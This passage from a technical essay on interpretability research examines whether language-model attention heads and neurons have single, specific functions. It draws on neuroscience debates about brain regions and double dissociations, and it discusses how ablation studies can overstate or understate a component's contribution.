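But it doesn't cover everything such a head does. In the open model Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues examined where the main successor head, 12.0, improved predictions on ordinary text. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in the loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict items that come later in an order than one already in the text (the greater-than behaviour). These three uses together accounted for about a third of the reduction, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. The four descriptions therefore cover about 71% of this head's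 benefit, compared with about 77% of head 10.7's effect for a single description. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

Succession and greater-than may be the same operation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports an informal replication in an 18-layer model, which passed numbers, letters, days and months through each head's weights and recorded which other items the head would favour. For about 80% of the items, the strongest successor head favoured the next item most. For "1", it also favoured "3", "4", "two", "second" and "February". It nearly always lowered items that came earlier in the series. A head like this would help with greater-than comparisons without an additional mechanism. But nobody has shown that head 12.0 in Pythia works the same way.

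Copying and acronyms are harder to include. Copying "Monday" gives "Monday" again, and an acronym needs the initial of a word that may not belong to any series. When Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns that recurred across all the heads in their model, they found succession and copying as separate patterns. One could still say that head 12.0 attends to an earlier token and raises the logit of a related token. That description would cover all four uses, but it would also fit many other attention heads, and it doesn't specify whether "Monday" should lead to "Monday", "Tuesday" or "M".

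Even the narrower description has had limited testing. Anthropic's researchers ablated each head while the model processed sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads whose weights looked most like those of successor heads ranked first, third and fifth by the damage their ablation caused. But the researchers left open whether these heads also work in numbered lists, with years, or in sentences such as "The next day, Tuesday".

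### The same dispute about brain regions

Neuroscientists ran into this problem as brain scans accumulated. In 2000, Cohen and colleagues found a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that was more active when people looked at words than at checkerboards. They concluded that the region identifies the visual forms of words. In other experiments, the same region was also active when people named pictures or patches of colour, or read braille.

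Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, explains why it matters whether a brain region's several uses amount to one function. Researchers often infer a mental function $F$ from activity in a region $R$, and the inference is good only if $p(F \mid R)$ is high. Suppose one task in ten involves reading, and the region is active in every reading task and in half of the others. Then only $0.10/(0.10+0.45)$, or 18%, of the tasks that activate the region involve reading. The label "word form area" is also doubtful, because the evidence for it came from comparing only two tasks.

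Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that the labels were too specific and that each region should be named by an operation general enough to explain every pattern of activation. For the reading region they proposed "sensorimotor integration". Researchers could then reliably infer the function from activity in the region, and predict the activity from the function. Klein illustrates the attraction of this view with the fast Fourier transform, a routine that many operating systems include. An image program uses it to find fine detail that the program can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. Someone who knew only these two uses would miss the simplest fact about the routine, which is that it always converts a signal into its frequencies. Copy suppression likewise succeeds in describing several uses as one operation.

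Klein objects that a general description may be true but useless. At some level nearly all of the cortex integrates sensory and motor information, so the label "sensorimotor integration" can't explain why reading activates this region and not another. It is also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would rule out. Treating it as a placeholder for something more precise doesn't help if nothing more precise exists. In some diesel trucks, for example, the pistons drive the wheels most of the time, but when the engine brake is on they slow the truck by compressing air. The most general description Klein can find is that a piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps its speed steady, which is true of everything under the hood.

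The piston example is weaker than it looks, because in both modes the piston compresses gas in a cylinder. That description is general, and it also predicts that a leaking cylinder should impair both driving and braking. Klein's description is useless because it generalises over what the piston achieves for the truck rather than what the piston itself does. Michael Anderson's 2010 theory of neural reuse rests on a similar distinction. A brain region has a fixed working, which is the operation it performs, and many uses, because different networks use the same operation for different purposes.

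Every attention head in a trained language model has a fixed working, since it applies the same matrices to every input. But the matrices of one head in GPT-2 Small contain nearly 200,000 numbers, and there may be no short description that summarises them. Neuroscience has a similar problem. Researchers long described area MT, part of the visual cortex, as a motion detector, but it also represents depth, depending on what visual information is available. Modellers have produced several accounts of what MT computes, but no single account that covers them all. Some philosophers take this as evidence that a region's function depends on context. A defender of fixed workings can reply that the right model may not have been found yet, but they could give the same reply however long the search failed.

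Klein favours functions that depend on context, meaning the network a region is working in at the time. If a region has function $F$ in context $C$, then $F$ is its function whenever it is active in $C$. This approach keeps the specific descriptions, which constrain theories. A finding that a region identifies written words during reading would rule out some accounts of reading, even if the region does something else during picture naming.

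It is hard to know which situations belong to the same context. One brain region is more active when people see faces than when they see houses. Kanwisher and colleagues took this as evidence of a module for faces, while Ishai and colleagues took it as evidence of one recognition process that faces and houses engage to different degrees. Klein concedes that researchers may be badly wrong about how to divide up tasks, and proposes to settle the question by checking which tasks produce distinguishable patterns across the whole brain. He cites a 2010 analysis by Lenartowicz and colleagues of tasks that psychologists group under "cognitive control". The patterns for response selection, response inhibition and working memory were relatively distinct, but the pattern for task switching was much harder to distinguish from the others, which suggests that task switching may not be a separate function.

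Without an independent way to identify contexts, a researcher using Klein's approach could accommodate any surprising result by declaring a new context. Klein found a similar weakness in Price and Friston's approach, where a role can be so general that it excludes no result.

McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that neither approach works as a general treatment of regions with several functions. The evidence on attention heads supports this view. Head 10.7 mostly fits one general operation, while no useful general operation seems to cover the three behaviours of the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers therefore have to settle the question separately for each component.

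### Testing a description on new inputs

A general description of a component is better than a list of its uses if it correctly predicts what the component does on inputs that weren't used to write the description, including inputs where the component should do nothing. A list doesn't predict what the component will do on a new kind of input, and a description that is too vague would fit anything the component did.

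The answer head does not yet meet this standard, because Luger and colleagues have no description of it that they could check against every example in a large dataset. They can only observe that the small sample they have looked at so far fits the same loose template.

Testing a precise description on more cases can show where it fails. The line-width head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The natural description would have covered all of these years, since the tokenizer splits them in the same way, and none of the examples the researchers had already examined suggested a cut-off.

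They also found a head whose role was clear on prompts they designed and much less clear elsewhere. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This suggests a general rule that the head links an item to whatever doesn't belong with it. In a passage about Zambia, the rule explained why the head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an ordinary "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. But many of the passages where the head was most active didn't clearly fit the rule, and some weren't about places. The researchers concluded that they had found part of what the head does with places.

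Rivière and Trott (2025) made this sort of challenge systematic in *Start Making Sense(s)*, using what they call stress tests. They studied how models resolve ambiguous words, using sentence pairs such as "She liked the friendly lamb" and "She liked the marinated lamb", where "lamb" means an animal in one and a meat in the other. People had rated how related the two senses were, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in those ratings the model's representations of "lamb" could explain. They then looked for heads that attended from "lamb" to the word that settled its meaning, and whose attention to that word grew during training as the model's performance improved.

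In Pythia-14M, a tiny model with 14 million parameters, heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 fitted this profile. It would have been easy to call them disambiguation heads. In every sentence, however, the informative word came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have looked the same. Rivière and Trott tried three challenges:

| Challenge | What a disambiguation head should do | Result in Pythia-14M |
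|---|---|---|
| Compare with attention to the previous word in general | Attend more strongly when that word settles the meaning | Both heads did at some point in training, but only head 2 did at the end |
| Insert words, as in "friendly sort of lamb" | Still attend to "friendly" | Head 1 did, but head 2 attended mainly to "of" |
| Let a verb or another noun settle the meaning, as in "He swung the bat" | Attend to that word instead | Largely different heads did this, and the heads for verbs were not the heads for nouns |

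Head 2 passed the first challenge and would have kept its label if the researchers had stopped there, but neither head passed all three. Rivière and Trott conclude that the heads perform simpler operations that contribute to disambiguation for certain nouns in certain positions.

In Pythia-410M, by contrast, several heads attended to the informative word even when it moved and when its part of speech changed. Head 14 in layer 1 passed all three challenges. Rivière and Trott speculate that a larger model has room for more abstract functions, but they compared only two sizes in detail, and neither is large by current standards.

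The challenges tested only where the heads attend, which is part of their role. To test whether the heads matter, the researchers set their query and key matrices to zero and compared the damage with that from ablating other heads in the same layers. In the 14M model, the share of variation explained started at 0.15 and fell by about 0.03 more than in the comparison. In the 410M model, it started at 0.52, and the extra fall averaged about 0.001 across layers and was undetectable in the best-performing layer. Removing the heads with the more general attention patterns therefore made much less difference. This may be because the 410M model has 16 times as many heads, and others perform the same function. The ablations also used only the original sentences, because nobody had collected human ratings for the altered ones, so they don't show that any head helps with disambiguation when the informative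 word is a verb or is further away.

Even "disambiguation" may be too narrow a label for the heads that passed. Rivière and Trott suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" is unambiguous. If the heads attend just as strongly from "pork" to "marinated", they probably connect words to their context in general, and disambiguation is one use of that.

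## Testing whether a component is specific to a behaviour

Ablation can show that a behaviour needs a component, but not that the component serves this behaviour more than others. A model needs its embeddings to choose between "Mary" and "John", for example, and for everything else it does. Similarly, if the heads that Rivière and Trott studied connect words to their context in general, removing them might harm disambiguation, but it should also harm many other behaviours. Specificity is the degree to which altering a component harms one behaviour more than others, so measuring it requires testing several behaviours.

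### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain-damaged patients. Their standard answer is the double dissociation, which Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, traces to work by Teuber in 1955. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation, and two patients with opposite single dissociations form a double dissociation. For example, patient KT could read every regular word and every invented word in a test but only 47% of irregular words, while patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some psychologists concluded that the brain has one system for looking up known words and another for applying spelling rules.

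In a network, researchers can cause the damage themselves. Suppose they remove component X, then restore it and remove component Y:

| | Fall in score on task 1 | Fall in score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove X | 50 points | 5 points |
| Remove Y | 5 points | 50 points |

The first row is a single dissociation. It could mean that X serves task 1, or that task 1 is more fragile and any damage of this size would lower its score by about 50 points. Bullinaria demonstrated this kind of fragility in a network of 100 hidden units, which he trained on regular items that followed a consistent rule and irregular items that didn't. During training, the weight changes for regular items reinforced one another, while those for irregular items tended to cancel out, so the network learned the regular items more securely. When he removed connections at random, irregular items failed before equally common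 regular ones, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind. KT's difficulty with irregular words could have a similar cause.

The second row rules out the possibility that task 1 is simply more fragile. If it were, removing Y should also have harmed task 1 more than task 2.

However, opposite preferences are not enough to show specificity. Suppose light damage leaves scores of 90 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and heavy damage leaves 20 and 50. The system does better on task 1 after light damage but better on task 2 after heavy damage, yet both tasks may depend on the same resource and decline at different rates as it runs out. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. In the table above, removing X harms task 1 more than removing Y does, and harms task 2 less. A difference in the overall amount of damage can't explain both results, provided that more damage never improves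 a score. The small drops still need careful interpretation, because other components may have compensated for the missing one.

### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation is better evidence than a single one, but it doesn't show that the brain or the network has a separate module for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network trained to read 40 words. The network converted a word's letters into features of its meaning and then into its pronunciation. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped the network settle on a known meaning.

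Removing direct connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Two patients showed a similar pattern: one read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% and 67%. Yet the network had no component dedicated to either kind of word, because every word used both sets of connections. Concrete words had more meaning features and so made more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections.

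Bullinaria replies that this result doesn't conflict with his own view, because the two sets of connections do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call these sets modules. He also argues that earlier networks had produced misleading double dissociations because they were so small that single units acted as modules. These double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, although this could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. He allows one exception, which is that damage spread across a whole network can produce a true double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity protect items in different ways.

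Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-mechanism network whose performance after damage varied along a bell curve. The cases at the two ends looked like a double dissociation. Plaut found that lesions of the same size had varying effects, so he warned against relying on single patients. The same risk arises when a researcher ablates hundreds of attention heads on dozens of tasks and reports the two most striking results.

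A reliable double dissociation therefore shows that two parts contribute differently to two tasks, but not that either part serves only one of them. The psychologist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case together with other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative if a theory has trouble explaining it, as some network models do with WB's reading.

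### Specificity in language-model circuits

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it to see whether the behaviour fails, or by keeping only the circuit to see whether the behaviour survives. Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a circuit should also be specific to its task and consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one prompt to the next.

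The study used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Most tests were run twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. Each model has 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks in total, and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

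For each task, the researchers took 1,000 prompts and paired each with an altered version that had a different answer. They estimated the importance of every unit with two methods:

- EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, averaged over five steps from one prompt to the other.
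- RelP (relevance patching) uses the same difference in activation, but calculates the gradient with modified rules that, for example, treat the attention patterns as constants.

For prompt $i$, let $C_i$ be the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's units that belong to the task circuit:

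$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad n=1000.$$

To test whether a circuit mattered, they set its units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of units damages a model, so they compared the result with the removal of a random set $R$ from outside the circuit, designed to have the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks. If $\text{acc}(S)$ is the accuracy after removing $S$, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the intact model, then

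$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R)-\text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}.$$

Finally, they compared each task's own circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when they remove the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

For the imaginary components X and Y, the same calculation gives a gap of 50 − 5 = 45 points on each task. If each task depended equally on X and Y, the gap would be 0.

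| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific, but they covered only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered on any one prompt. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave the same contrast, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

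### Exceptions and weak points

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into components used by both tasks and components used by only one. They ran this test only on heads and blocks, and kept only those that appeared in the circuit for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. But removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

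The John-and-Mary task was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. A related test in Gemma 2 2B suggests a reason. It used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 256 features that recurred across John-and-Mary prompts did not reduce accuracy, but removing each prompt's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

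Sparse-autoencoder features did not combine the consistency of heads and blocks with the specificity of neurons. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for heads and blocks on every task. Most of the advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. But the test covered only one model, and the autoencoders failed to capture up to 53% of the variation in a layer's activations. The researchers left the uncaptured part in place during the ablations, so it could have carried some of the information they were trying to remove.

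The near-zero specificity gap for heads and blocks under EAP-IG is less surprising given what the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. Removing either set would probably ruin performance on almost any task, in which case the effects of the two ablations can't differ by much. This objection applies less to the division into shared and exclusive components because it used smaller sets.

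The large circuits also affect the necessity scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for an exactly matched random control. Some of the circuit's apparent importance may therefore come from losing MLP blocks in general. With RelP, which selected fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, specificity gaps were about 13 points in those models but close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. Removing RelP's circuits of heads and blocks did only slightly more damage than removing random sets.

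The neuron circuits differ greatly in size, and the specificity gap does not correct for this. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions contained about 170 neurons, while the circuit for the colour questions contained nearly 6,900. Part of the colour circuit's effect on its own task could come from its size. Size can't explain the result for the hard science questions, because intervening on their own small circuit removed at least 55% of the model's accuracy on them, while intervening on the other circuits, which averaged about 2,600 neurons, removed no more than 31%.

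The two attribution methods also differed on which units mattered. Their scores for heads and blocks had a rank correlation of only 0.36. The methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap (the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit) of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 for heads and blocks. The choice of method therefore changed the list of components more than the choice of task did. Different circuits can sometimes perform a task equally well, so this difference doesn't prove that either list is wrong, but it makes any single list hard to trust as a description of the task.

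### The shared components of Llama-3.2-3B

In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later components can use, but they did not analyse the blocks.

They did examine where the other three components, all attention heads, attended from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task. Head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Head 9.21 divided its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt, and attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Head 15.18 sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, particularly the digits in addition problems, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in the John-and-Mary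 task. Head 15.18 may therefore perform a general operation that finds the content a task depends on, but attention patterns alone don't establish what any of the heads contributes.

Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions, where a shared procedure is much less likely. Overlap between circuits therefore can't by itself distinguish a shared procedure from components that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues took the overlap between the names and colours tasks as a sign that both use the same procedure, but they also had evidence from observing how the mover heads responded to changes in the inhibition heads.

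### Specialised sets of neurons

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much more specialisation in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

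Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed slightly and had different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Using attribution patching, the researchers identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to each task. Across six models, the overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

They then gave the neurons for one task the values they would take on the altered problem, and measured the effect on another task. This covered all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks:

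| Domain of the altered neurons | Mean fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Mean fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The language and formal reasoning rows show the pattern of a double dissociation. Every set within a model had the same number of neurons, so the differences can't come from removing more neurons for one task than for another. Replacing activations with zero or with their averages gave similar results.

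Shared vocabulary could also explain the overlap. Social problems mention people and feelings, for example, so the neurons they share may respond to those words without taking part in social reasoning. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which represents many of the same words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning. This comparison does not isolate the ability to reason, because GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models. Separate controls for the similarity of the prompts give more direct evidence that vocabulary doesn't explain all of the overlap.

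Even within a domain, most important neurons differed from task to task, so the groups are loose, and a neuron that matters for several arithmetic problems could still have other uses. Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. The ablations support a narrower claim, because all the models learned from human-written text, which may already reflect divisions in human thought.

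### Lesions to individual weights

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation in individual weights, a finer unit than neurons. They used six multilingual models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on different languages and estimated each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient. This gave them a "core" set of weights that mattered across languages and separate sets that mattered especially for English, Chinese or French. For each lesion, they zeroed the top 1% of weights within one of these sets.

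They measured how well the models' internal representations of *The Little Prince* predicted brain activity in scans of 112 people who had listened to the book in their native language for about 100 minutes. Removing the core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60.32%. Removing the weights for one language mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language and left the models' representations of the three languages clearly separated.

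The language-specific lesions are more informative than the core lesion. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the core weights raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Choosing at random from the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 150,000. A model this badly damaged would probably be worse at predicting almost anything, so the drop in prediction accuracy is weak evidence about what the core weights do for language in particular. The language-specific lesions left the models working, and their effects depended on the listener's language. Cui and colleagues had chosen those weights for their importance to one language, so some specificity was to be expected. But they did not use the brain scans to choose the weights, so the scans provide a partly independent test.

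### Whether the choice of unit explains the conflict

The difference between whole components and neurons explains most of the apparent conflict between Li and Subramani's results and those of Han and colleagues. Both studies found that sets of neurons can be specific to particular kinds of task. Han and colleagues also found that the sets for all four domains overlapped little but were concentrated in the same middle and later layers. Zeroing a whole MLP block in one of those layers would therefore remove neurons for several domains, and the block would appear unspecific even if many of its neurons were specialised.

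The amount removed also matters. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks included more than half of a model's MLP blocks, while their neuron circuits usually contained a few per cent of the neurons or less. When they built neuron circuits from the top 30% of units for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues found the same pattern of specialisation when they varied their threshold from 0.05% to 5% of neurons. One MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains about 3.6% of the model's neurons, so a set about as large as a whole block can still be specific if researchers select its neurons individually.

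However, a finer unit isn't necessarily specific to one behaviour. Cui and colleagues found individual weights that mattered across languages because they selected for that property. Li and Subramani selected units that mattered to one task without excluding those that also mattered to others, and they ask whether future methods could account for specificity from the start.

Li and Subramani's finding about consistency also still stands. In their neuron circuits, the neurons that mattered were mostly not the same on every prompt. Han and colleagues' results do not show whether this holds for their neurons, because they identified only one set for each task.

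## Why removing a component can misstate its contribution

Most of the specificity tests measure a component's contribution by how much the score falls after an ablation, but side effects of the removal can distort this measure. If other components make up for the loss, the contribution looks too small. The same happens to the combined contribution when a researcher removes several components with opposing effects. If the removal also takes out something that the rest of the network relied on, the contribution looks too large. The value that replaces the component's output also has effects of its own, which can distort the result in either direction.

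### Compensation

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 logits to the right answer. A researcher ablates it, and the contributions of later components rise by 1.4 logits. The right answer then loses only

$$2.0 - 1.4 = 0.6$$

logits, less than a third of what the head was adding. Rushing and Nanda call the difference self-repair and define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is $-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$.

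The backup name movers in the John-and-Mary circuit were an early example. The researchers who found them suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare components. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary by studying a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time and compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the sum above.

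Some of this compensation came from components that stopped lowering the answer's logit. Late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted it is missing. If a head adds 2.0 logits to the answer and a later block responds by subtracting 1.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the answer loses 0.6. That is a fair measure of the difference the head makes in the intact model, although the head writes 2.0. The answer also loses 0.6 if there is no such subtraction and a backup head adds 1.4 only after the ablation, but then 0.6 understates what the original head was doing.

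Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already there. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at each step measured the contributions of later neurons and other small parts of the model. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup component that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 contributed more as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the John-and-Mary circuit also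 responded proportionally, all contributing more as the signal weakened.

These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but a proportional response doesn't by itself show that a component opposed the answer beforehand. Its contribution could have been zero in the intact model and risen steadily from there. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components or tasks.

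Rushing and Nanda had found a less orderly picture when they ablated individual heads on ordinary text. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a head that was helping improved the prediction. They traced part of the effect to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. If the new scale is $S'$, the logit of the right token changes by

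$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

when nothing else responds. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head reduces the scale so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later component has changed its output.

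Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues find that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the head's direct effect and the second is a share of the compensation. The interventions also differ. Replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text probably changes the norm of the residual stream more than moving one or two neurons between values they normally take.

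"Backup" may also be a misleading label for these heads. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. In the John-and-Mary task, the heads start copying if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Perhaps they copy a name whenever no earlier head has done so. But Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for induction heads and previous token heads, so this explanation can't cover every component.

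### How much compensation can hide

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation into parts that add up to the whole. They removed the heads that retrieve "Mary" in the John-and-Mary task and measured the contribution lost, $D$. The harm $H$ that reaches the output is then

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $R$ is the gain from copy-suppression heads that now suppress less, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from $R$, 0.51 from $B$ and the remaining 0.14 or so from $N$.

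The researchers then prevented some of the repair. They repeated the ablation while holding the copy-suppression heads, and the other heads that responded most, at their normal outputs:

| Model | Direct contribution of the removed heads | Fall in score, ordinary ablation | Fall in score, responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
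| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ordinary ablation makes the retrieval heads look slightly harmful, but holding the responding heads fixed reveals almost all of the retrieval heads' contribution. In the two larger models, the fall with the responding heads held fixed exceeds the direct contribution, probably because the intervention also affects later components that remained free to change. This control therefore reveals compensation but doesn't measure the removed heads' contribution exactly. A quicker check is to compare the total effect of an ablation with the component's direct effect. A much smaller total effect is a sign of compensation, although the comparison can't show whether other components took over the removed component's work or stopped opposing it.

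Larger models compensated for less of the damage from ablation. When Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that each removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, the 410M model ended up slightly above its original score, while the 12B model remained 0.38 logits below its own. This is partly because the smaller model had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with only 0.2 in the 12B model. The finding comes from one task with templated prompts, but if it holds more widely, ablation is most likely to understate a component's contribution in small models, where researchers have done much of their circuit analysis.

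These numbers may overstate how much the error matters for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Cancellation

Removing a group of components can have little effect even if nothing compensates for them, because some may have supported the right answer while others opposed it. Wang (2026) reports this in a single-author preprint, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, for heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that combining the average outputs of such heads gives a "function vector". Adding the antonym vector can make a model produce antonyms without examples in the prompt.

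Wang used three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. In one family of tasks the rule was a simple comparison, such as whether the sum exceeds 7, and in the other it involved divisibility. The score was the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one.

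To sort the heads, Wang kept the fifth pair the same, changed the rule in the examples, and measured how each head's direct output moved the score. Heads that moved it towards the right label are "writers", and heads that moved it away are "cancellers". Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts. These are the results for the 410M model on the comparison rules:

| Removed | Change in score, set to zero | Accuracy, set to zero | Change in score, set to mean | Accuracy, set to mean |
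|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 54.6% | – | 54.6% |
| 8 writers | −0.25 | 49.4% | −0.34 | 49.2% |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | 61.4% | +0.29 | 62.0% |
| Both groups | 0.00 | 57.6% | −0.17 | 57.6% |

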